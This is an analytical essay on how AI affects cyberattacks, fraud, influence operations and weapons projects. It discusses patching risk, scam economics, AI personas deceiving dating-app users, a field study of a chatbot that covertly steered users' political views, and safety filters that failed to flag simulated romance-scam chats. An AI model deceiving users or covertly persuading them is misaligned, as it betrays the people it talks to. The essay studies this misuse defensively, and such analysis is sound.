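Attackers often exploit a flaw before a fix is available. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity journalist Nicole Perlroth wrote in November that the "mean time to exploit" had fallen to minus seven days. Presumably this means that attacks began, on average, a week before a fix came out. The figure is second-hand and easy to misread. The average would be minus seven if attackers exploited half of the flaws 30 days before the fix and the other half 16 days after it, and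 an organisation that installed every fix within two weeks would then still be protected from attacks on half of the flaws.

Publishing a fix can help attackers because it reveals the flaw. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to study security patches and work out the flaws they fix. An organisation that is slow to update may therefore be in more danger after a fix is published than before.

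### The outages of November 2026

Updating quickly is also risky. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a string of failures in a single week. Microsoft's email and workplace services went down on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all had outages the next day.

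Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's network outage to urgent patching. In October, AI had helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used across much of the web, and Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" after administrators patched them. The NSA said only that the network, which carries classified information, went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts can be true, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance.

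The link is weaker for the other outages. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said AI played no part. McAfee relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to close gaps found by AI. JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug, which doesn't settle whether it was installing a security fix at the time. The NSA case is the only one where a named official has made the connection.

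If AI makes break-ins more likely, a careful administrator can have good reason to skip some patch tests and accept more outages. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten days of testing would prevent a 2% risk of an outage costing $500,000. Skipping the tests then costs $10,000 on average. If each day without the patch carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in costing $1 million, ten days of waiting also costs $10,000, so the two choices are equally good. If AI triples the daily chance of a break-in, waiting costs $30,000, and skipping some of the tests becomes the better choice.

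Clayton expects more tech outages as companies and agencies modernise old systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes former security officials who warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime.

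### Whether cheap discovery helps defenders or attackers

Defenders have a large advantage because they see new software first. A company that searches its code before release can remove a flaw without persuading anyone to install an update. The Golden Gate Institute adds that defenders spend considerably more overall than attackers, so a tool that searches systematically should help defenders more. Anthropic expects strong models to eventually make important software much safer. It regards the present as a dangerous transition in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

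The argument that attackers have the advantage rests on software already in use, which isn't made safer by searching new code for flaws before release. Attackers don't have to repair anything or keep a business running, and they can choose the victims that are slowest to update. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems whose designers never planned for today's threats.

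Fixing only some of a program's flaws helps, but it may not be enough. If a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker who needs just one has a 5% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. Fixing 90 of the flaws cuts that to 40%. But if better AI raises the attacker's chance for each flaw to 50%, the attacker will almost certainly find one of the remaining ten. The easier flaws are to find, the closer defenders have to get to fixing all of them. Defenders would be better off in practice than in this example, because some flaws are easier to find than others, and defenders with the same tools would tend to fix those first.

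Somewhat reassuringly, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck presents this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the low number could equally mean that private reporting, which aims to get a fix out before attackers learn of a flaw, is working. Some exploitation also probably goes unnoticed. Agent-run attacks have so far mostly used old weaknesses, so most organisations would currently prevent more break-ins by installing existing fixes than by finding more flaws.

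That may change as strong models spread. AISI's comparisons of open-weight and closed models suggest that early access gives defenders a lead of roughly half a year over anyone relying on open-weight models, though the comparisons test whole attacks rather than the search for new flaws. Maintainers took about half a year to fix the first 629 of the flaws Claude found in open-source software.

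## Fraud: conversation, trust and getting the money out

A criminal who can talk someone into sending money doesn't need a software flaw, but does have to reach people, hold a conversation, earn their trust, obtain a payment and cash out. AI models could chat convincingly years before they could take over a network, so fraud is a good case for studying what happens once an early stage becomes easy to automate.

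Long before that, Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that fraud is limited by the time scammers waste on people who will never pay. He and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio also argued that thieves have plenty of stolen passwords but too few people to move the money. Cheap AI conversation should ease the first limit but, on the face of it, not the second.

### The cost of people who never pay

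Many scam emails offer a share of a fortune stuck in Nigeria, although the country's name alone now makes many readers suspicious. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that 51% of such emails in an online collection named Nigeria as the source of the money, and a further 34% named another West African country. Scammers could easily choose a less suspicious country. Herley argues that they don't because sending an email costs almost nothing, while every reply starts a long correspondence. A ridiculous story puts off people who would otherwise reply, take up hours of the scammer's time and then back out.

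Let *d* be the share of people who would pay if the scammer worked on them, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of working on someone who doesn't pay. Working on everybody is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a conversation that leads nowhere costs a scammer $20 in labour and a victim who pays brings in $2,000. The scammer then needs about one person in every 100 to pay in order to break even. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. The scammer can then afford to answer nearly everyone who writes back, and no longer needs an implausible story to screen out all but the most gullible.

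This formula assumes that the scammer can't tell good prospects from bad. Most can tell a little, and Herley showed that they have to be much choosier when good prospects are rare, because wrong guesses about the many people who won't pay soon wipe out the profit. In one example, when payers fell from one person in 100,000 to one in a million, the number of victims fell a thousandfold. By the same mathematics, cutting the cost of each conversation to a tenth would then raise the number of victims about a hundredfold. As conversations get cheaper, scammers should therefore target many people they used to leave alone.

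Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on how often different emails succeed. The Nigerian emails may come mostly from beginners who copy a familiar format and rarely earn anything. That would undermine Herley's explanation of the wording, but his arithmetic about wasted time would still hold. The Golden Gate Institute reached a similar forecast through different reasoning. It expected AI agents to increase scams that need long exchanges with many victims, but perhaps not scams aimed at a few rich people, because the number of such targets is limited.

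### Plenty of passwords, few mules

A thief with a stolen banking password still can't easily keep the money he takes, as Florêncio and Herley explained in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). American rules require banks to refund consumers nearly all the money taken this way. A bank can afford this only if it can usually reverse the transfers. Otherwise any customer could send money to a friend, call it theft and collect a refund.

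The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone with a bank account who receives the stolen money and passes it on in a way that the bank can't undo. Many mules think they have found a real job. Once the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule owes the missing money.

Stolen passwords were far more plentiful than money mules. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers saw it collect 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, most handle only one transfer, so using all those passwords would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Sellers also asked 5% or less of the account balance for stolen logins, though nobody had seen a sale go through. Such low prices make little sense unless getting the money out is most of the work. Florêncio and Herley suggested that making passwords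 harder to steal might not reduce the harm at all.

The argument covers only the accounts of American consumers. According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs objected that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which bear such losses themselves. But a thief who robs a business still needs somewhere to send the money.

The argument has a bigger gap now, because in many frauds the victims make the payment themselves, and banks refund these payments much less often than unauthorised ones. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle. In 2023 these banks refunded customers in 12% of cases where a scammer had tricked them into paying, compared with 38% of cases where they hadn't authorised the payment.

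A bank is less likely to take back a payment that a scammer persuaded the victim to make. The password thief needed a mule to make the stolen money similarly hard to recover. The scammer still needs an account to receive the payment, but if persuasion becomes easier, that can weaken the second limit as well as the first.

### Who does the work in a romance scam

Romance-investment scams need more conversation than almost any other fraud. A scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks, then steers them towards a fake investment platform. Organised gangs run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to chat with the victims.

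*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, but 30 were more senior, including managers and money launderers. Low-level workers make the first contact and build trust, following scripts and playbooks. When a victim trusts them enough, they hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who gets the money.

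In one scam division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff contacted victims and built their trust. The paper's abstract gives this as the share of scam labour in general, but the staffing data come only from that division, and other gangs may split the work differently.

The figure means that about 260 people passed conversations to about 40, some of whom managed the operation or laundered money. If AI did all the work of the 260, the senior staff could still handle only as many victims as before, unless they had time to spare. The gang would save money on housing and guarding its workers but wouldn't necessarily defraud more people. It could also choose more carefully which victims to pass on, and so earn more from the same number.

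All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. None described an AI running the whole trust-building stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI by the message. Gangs kept the final stage for their most skilled people because one mistake there could waste weeks of work and because they had to improvise when a victim resisted.

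More recent accounts describe much the same arrangement. At a security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank showed software that tracks each victim from first message to final payment and suggests replies. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), Huber stressed that such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the scam. Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) describes a worker who handled many victims at once and had four days to make each one fall in love. AI seems to have let each worker manage more conversations, but the gangs still found it worthwhile to hold the workers.

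### A week of chatting with an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust without a worker. They told volunteers they would text with two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was in fact an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

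Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the person asked. In questionnaires afterwards, they reported more trust in the AI than in the person (p = 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and weaker for reliability.

The result on installing the app is less solid than it looks. The percentages represent about ten and four people, so the difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if everyone who complied with the human partner also complied with the AI. The two partners also recommended different apps, so the difference may reflect the volunteers' preference for one app.

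The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in the compounds, a desperate need to succeed. The AI was also much more engaging, and volunteers sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. People who will install a free app for a new friend may still refuse to send their savings.

The trial is better evidence that an AI can pass for a person over a week of texting. Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of those who did decided they were talking to a human. Twenty of the 22 identified the AI only after the researchers revealed that one partner was one, and hindsight probably helped. Under Herley's formula, an AI can change the business even if it does somewhat worse than an experienced scammer, as long as it costs far less.

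AI companies would also struggle to spot such conversations from the text alone. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-scam conversations through content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters did not correctly flag any of them, since making friends with a stranger looks harmless.

### Dating apps with thousands of AI personas

Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages as the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

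Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, at most 94 per user on average. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours a day would send 480 a day, so matching Claude's output would take about 350 people working every day, more than the roughly 260 who chatted with targets in the Myanmar division.

The studio still hired real people and mixed their profiles with the AI ones, at about one human profile for every three AI profiles. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the work people did. The hired people took live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the app was genuine. They also sent messages, choosing from replies that a second AI model had suggested.

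Unlike a romance scam, the apps earned money in small amounts from the conversation itself, because users paid for further messages with coins they bought in the app. The studio didn't have to build a fake investment platform or persuade anyone to hand over their life savings. The case therefore shows AI holding conversations on an industrial scale and earning enough trust to keep people making small payments, but it doesn't show that AI can do what the senior staff in a compound do. Anthropic doesn't say how much the apps earned or how long a typical user stayed.

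The studio avoided the hardest part of fraud by choosing a business with small payments. Other scammers could do the same. If conversation costs almost nothing, taking $30 each from many people may pay better than spending weeks on one person. However, frequent small charges give payment companies more chances to notice a pattern.

### Live video calls

The studio hired people for video calls because Claude couldn't make them. Gressel and colleagues found that compounds were already routinely using face-swapping software on short calls to make a persona seem real. The software means the worker doesn't have to look like the persona, but someone still has to sit in front of the camera. A fully artificial caller would remove that need.

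Scam recruiters were still looking for people to appear on camera in late October 2026. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes an advertisement for a model in Pakistan to work from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. for $4,000 to $5,000 a month. A security analyst who has read thousands of such advertisements said it had the marks of recruitment for video calls in romance scams. If the pay is real, appearing on camera is a scarce skill in this trade that cheap software can't yet replace well enough. But the offer may be false, since gangs often lure workers with promises they don't keep.

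Some video frauds need neither a live person nor a convincing deepfake. *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam* (David, 2026) reports on an FBI alert about North Korean hackers who hijack people's accounts and use them to invite their contacts to video meetings. The "caller" is a recording of an earlier victim. The hackers use the meeting to get the target to install harmful software, and the FBI puts the thefts at more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. A familiar face on a short call was enough because the target already trusted the person whose account sent the invitation.

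AI can also handle phone calls, at least in experiments. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites controlled tests in which automated callers persuaded a substantial share of people to give away sensitive information. Long video calls are harder to automate because the face has to respond naturally to whatever the victim says or asks for. They will probably remain a human task for longer than text or voice, but paying people several thousand dollars a month to do them gives scammers a strong reason to automate them. That could happen quickly, though there isn't enough public evidence to predict the year.

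David advises confirming a meeting through a separate channel. This check doesn't depend on spotting flaws in a fake face, so it should keep working as the fakes improve.

### Bank accounts and cryptocurrency

Once a victim has agreed to pay, the offender needs somewhere to receive the money. A case in the FBI's annual report suggests that accounts for this can be hard to get. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, which the bank then froze. The account's owner was also a scam victim, whom the offenders had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the report of the Missouri fraud helped the city's bank recall the money. Either the gang had no better account for its largest theft or it hadn't noticed the freeze.

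Romance-investment scams depend less on bank accounts. Cryptocurrency was involved in $7.2 billion of the $8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to investment fraud in 2025. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so the scammer doesn't need a mule to make it final. The argument about scarce mules therefore applies best to stolen passwords and diverted company payments, and much less to investment fraud, which has the largest reported losses.

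Scammers still have to turn cryptocurrency into money they can spend. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion of stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, and that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are caught. At almost $19 billion a year, the need to launder money is clearly not stopping the trade, though it may slow it or take a large share of the proceeds. A rise in launderers' fees would be better evidence of a bottleneck than the total amount laundered.

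Trust also delays the victim's complaint. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% didn't know they were being scammed. People who believe their investment is growing won't ask anyone to stop a payment. This helps explain why the FBI's team got banks to freeze only $679 million that year, about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the bureau.

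Satyam and colleagues propose using AI decoys to reduce the supply of accounts that scammers use to receive money. A decoy poses as a victim and keeps talking until the scammer reveals where to send the money, so that defenders can report the account. The scammer has to guess who is real, and a wrong guess means either losing a victim's payment or exposing an account that may be costly to replace.

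In their simulations, scamming became unprofitable once decoys made up more than a certain share of the people a scammer talked to. When both sides improved at the same pace, the defenders gained more. These results come from a mathematical model with assumed costs, not from a trial against real gangs. Herley's older idea was to waste scammers' time with fake victims, which hurts them much less when an AI does the talking. The newer approach holds up better because losing an account hurts scammers as much as before.

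### Rising losses and more compounds

Losses reported to the FBI were 26% higher in 2025 than in 2024, and reported losses to investment fraud rose by 32%. Complaints about investment fraud rose by 52%, so the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Herley's argument would lead us to expect this if conversation is becoming less work for scammers, since people with less money would then be worth pursuing. But the average would also fall if victims with smaller losses had become more willing to report them.

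Victims linked AI to 7% of their investment losses and 2% of their romance-scam losses. As with business email compromise, these shares are surely too low. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to gangs in Southeast Asia, and every insider there whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used it daily. We can't tell from the figures how much of the growth came from AI.

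AI has not emptied the scam compounds either. Fraud centres in Southeast Asia take an estimated $10 billion a year from Americans, according to Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026). Amnesty International counted 86 compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier despite a long government crackdown, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect large operations splitting into smaller ones. In August the Cambodian government said no compounds remained in the country, but Le reports that gangs have been regrouping in countries such as Myanmar, Vietnam and Pakistan.

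Gangs keep moving and replacing many workers, which they would have little reason to do if AI had already made human conversation unnecessary. This suggests that labour still limits romance scams to some extent, even though AI makes each worker more productive. The dating apps show that human conversation isn't technically necessary, so gangs may still use trafficked workers because they remain cheap enough, or because gangs are slow to change a system that makes them rich.

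Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure to speed up the move to automation, because an AI needs no dormitory or guards and gives police no building to raid. A crackdown would free people from captivity, which is reason enough to do it. But it could also push gangs to automate by making forced labour more expensive, so it might not reduce fraud for long. A gang without script workers would still need people to persuade victims to make large payments and to launder the money.

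## Influence operations: making content and finding an audience

In an influence operation, someone tries to shape public opinion or political decisions while hiding who is behind it. The operator chooses a message, invents people or organisations to deliver it, and publishes it. Real people or news outlets then have to pick it up, and the people who see it have to believe it or act on it. A romance scammer can make a living from a few victims, but a propagandist usually has to reach far more people and may never learn whether any of them changed their minds.

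AI makes the early stages of an influence operation easier, but the later ones depend on people the operator doesn't control. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people see a false story and it changes the minds of one in a thousand, or 100 people. Showing the same readers ten more versions might change hardly any more minds, while showing the first version to a million people would change 1,000 at the same rate.

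Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in May 2024 that AI had helped operators produce more content and translate it, but had not helped with their main challenge, which was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders can rarely measure an operation's effect on opinion, because they don't know what the operator wanted and many other things influence people's views. But a message has to reach a community before it can change anyone's beliefs there, and researchers can follow it from one community to the next. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) therefore proposes grading operations by how far they spread beyond where they started.

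| Category | How far the message has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | A pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
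| 4 | Mainstream media | An Iranian fake story about Qatar's World Cup, briefly reported by Reuters |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | WikiLeaks' offer to publish emails that Russian military intelligence stole from US Democrats in 2016 |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the Democrats' national chair after those emails came out |

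A high category is evidence that an operation's message reached people, but not that it persuaded them. Nimmo points out that a politician may repeat a message in a debate and everyone else may reject it.

### Thousands of articles, few readers

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described nine influence operations and rated eight of them on this scale. One was in Category One, three were in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content drew little or no engagement from real people.

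The largest producer of articles was a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite news for about 70 invented news sites, taking whichever political side the customer wanted. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic found no sign that they had spread beyond the network, and rated the operation Category Two.

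Anthropic says it stopped the agency before it could build an audience. But most of the fake accounts were created in June and July 2025, and the report covers only operations stopped from December onwards. The network therefore had at least four months to find readers.

Cheap articles might still be worth producing, since one success could make up for thousands of failures. If each of the 8,913 articles had the same independent chance of reaching a large audience, the lack of any known success would suggest that the chance was below about 1 in 3,000. But the articles weren't really independent, because they all appeared on sites that hardly anyone had heard of, and publishing more on the same sites wouldn't solve that problem.

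An Istanbul technology company sold a different service, which Anthropic also rated Category Two. It ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and used census data and millions of voter records to target Malaysians by constituency. The company's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account. Nobody outside the company has verified those figures. The software let users choose how many artificial views a target should get, so a client might have paid for views without reaching real people.

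Some of Anthropic's ratings may be too high. In Bangladesh, one person used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural voters. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. Nimmo's definition puts an operation that appears on many platforms without spreading further in Category Two.

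But the company may also have missed some readers. It can see what an operator prepares on Claude. After publication, it has to rely on public sources and other companies' data, which may not show what people share in private groups.

### Borrowing somebody else's audience

In Anthropic's cases, the operations that reached the most real people used state media, which already had listeners and viewers. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare pro-Russian scripts and posts for a radio station in the capital. According to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner created the station in 2017. Its broadcasts put the operation in Category Four. Claude also wrote employment contracts and helped score the staff's articles. AI therefore did much of the office's work, but the station had been set up years before such models existed.

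Two operations that OpenAI described in October 2026 also relied on other people's audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed mainly at opinion on the US-Iran war. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI rated them Category Five and Category Four, its first high-impact ratings. Few of its earlier cases had been rated above Category Two.

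The Russians set up a "Social Research Center" with an invented leader called Mia Clark. They recruited people in Latin America, who produced most of the centre's material and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

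An official denial is good evidence that a claim has reached an audience, since officials rarely answer claims that nobody has heard. It doesn't show how many people believed the claim, and it may spread the claim to people who had missed it.

The Russian campaign's widest-reaching success began in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. The operators needed a school, journalists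 and a politician to react, though none of them had to know about the operation.

AI seems to have contributed little to that success. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. In some of the reports, the operators claimed credit for events they hadn't caused, so the reports are poor evidence of impact unless someone else confirms them.

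The research centre's own part in reaching people is also unclear. Its local staff produced original research and real interviews with experts, which presumably made it look genuine, but the best evidence of reach comes from the fake recordings and the school event. Another Russian front, the International Burke Institute, looked impressive but did less well. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes it as a self-styled "expert community" based in Israel. Most posts about it had few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Three.

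The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered their articles to publications around the world. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. This was fewer than seven a month, a tiny fraction of the French agency's output. However, one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, but Antoniuk reports that these drew few likes, views or replies.

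Within one campaign, OpenAI could compare placing stories in established outlets with posting from fake accounts. Across the campaigns it examined, it found that the placed stories reached more people. But follower counts don't show how many people read a story, and CyberScoop notes that the published articles often drew few comments or reactions.

OpenAI thought both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, saw a larger role for AI in the Iranian case. He told NPR that AI made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to achieve a few years ago.

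If Linvill is right, better writing can help with distribution, because an editor who would reject clumsy English may accept a polished article. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. But the operators also placed work in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review, so the number of outlets overstates how many editors they fooled.

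### What experiments show about persuasion

Reach would matter less if AI were so persuasive that a small audience was enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on AI persuasion with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that urged them to sign a real petition, while others discussed a neutral topic with one. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

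The effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, so a signature didn't show that someone had been persuaded. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most also weren't the ones that got the most signatures. An operator might therefore find it easier to get sympathisers to act than to win over opponents.

The researchers paid everyone who took part in the experiments, so the results don't show that an operator could find people to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that outside a paid survey, the main bottleneck may be getting people to see or engage with the AI at all.

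Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this in a field experiment published in November, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

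| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how spread out people's opinions are. The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, but an effect of that size could matter in a close election.

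The stealth chatbot often failed to deliver its message, even though the researchers controlled the chatbot and had chosen a topic because it comes up easily. After five weeks, only a third of its users had come across a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's version, and by the end the share had risen to 60%.

By a rough estimate, limited reach cut the stealth chatbot's effect to about half that of the open conversation, and weaker persuasion cut it to about a fifth of that. Using the stealth chatbot raised the share of people who heard its side of the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If those people had shifted as much as people did after the open conversation, the average shift across the group would have been about 0.18, but it was 0.034.

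The stealth conversations may have been less persuasive for several reasons. They contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of their effect may also have worn off before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The stealth effect was larger among people whose conversations offered an opening to raise basic income in the last day before the final survey, but it was still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

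Arguing more often or more forcefully might have worked better, but it would also have been easier to notice. Even with this restrained chatbot, users were more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The experiment is most relevant to a company that secretly steers its own chatbot. Someone with a thousand fake accounts starts with no regular users, so reaching people is harder for them than it was for Velez and colleagues.

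### Artificial crowds and private conversations

AI agents might get round the difficulty of finding an audience by imitating one. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of agents could join online communities, adapt to how people there behave and create a false appearance of agreement. People who think a view is popular may then repeat it, which would give the operation a real audience.

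This argument concerns what agents could do and does not measure their reach. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a paper on the risks to African countries, distinguishes malicious AI swarms from ordinary networks of automated accounts and from fake personas that people direct. Members of a swarm keep partly stable identities, share information, adjust to reactions and pursue a goal with some independence. According to the paper, the components are already emerging, but there is no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

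The fake accounts in Anthropic's Malaysian and French cases are weak evidence against the idea that swarms are effective. They made it look as if they had an audience but attracted no visible real one. However, they lacked much of the independence that is supposed to make swarms work. The AI personas on dating apps did hold people's attention, though people on those apps were already looking for someone to talk to.

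Some influence operations don't need a large audience. People working for media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition movement had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on a scale that measures public spread. Because the conversations were private, the rating would have been no higher if the agent had convinced every contact.

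*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the more general criticism that the Breakout Scale suits operations that want to go viral, but not those that build relationships, join communities or work through individual conversations with an AI. The Iranian case is closer to the conversations that worked in the experiments than any fake news site is. Its operators found their listeners by taking over a trusted person's identity. Nobody has published a measurement of whether those listeners changed their minds.

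## Projects that need laboratories, materials or hardware

Somebody who has a design for a physical device still has to get the materials, build the device and find out whether it works, whereas an influence operation's articles exist as soon as they are written, even if nobody reads them. AI can help plan the sourcing, building and testing, but it can't make a missing part arrive or give a beginner manual skill, and a trial can fail for reasons that nobody put into the simulation.

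By Amdahl's law, faster computer work can't shorten a physical project to less than the time spent on building and testing. Better designs could save more time if they led to fewer rounds of testing. How much time AI saves therefore depends a lot on how many mistakes show up only in tests.

### Weapons developers with AI programmers

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers and gave several copies different jobs, such as writing code and reviewing it. The group then ran a live field test, which appears to have failed, and within hours the developers asked Claude what had gone wrong.

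Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The company could see little of the rest of the programme, so the cause of the failure may have been unrelated to the software. Engineers also expect some early tests to fail, and learn from those failures. But the group had also run simulations, which apparently did not predict the failure.

Three other cases in the report involved software for weapons, and Anthropic mentions no live test in any of them. In all four cases, the developers already had expertise and access to the hardware, and AI sped up their work by doing some of the programming. We can't tell from these cases whether people without that expertise and hardware would get as far as a test with AI's help.

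AI also helped with buying materials. Someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for suppliers and write orders for goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude and other software did much of the clerical work. Other companies still had to agree to sell and ship the goods, so a supplier that checked its customers could have refused.

### Skill that is hard to write down

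Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready, but a beginner with the same recipe may not know what to feel for. People who study biological weapons have long disagreed about how much the need for such knowledge protects the public, and AI has revived the argument.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: judgement that experts could explain but usually don't, physical skill like a baker's, and knowledge held by a group whose members each know part of what the work requires. Jia and colleagues, scientists at SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, argue that people make the barrier look higher than it is by lumping basic laboratory skills together with expert judgement. Expert judgement often takes years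 to acquire, but basic skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022.

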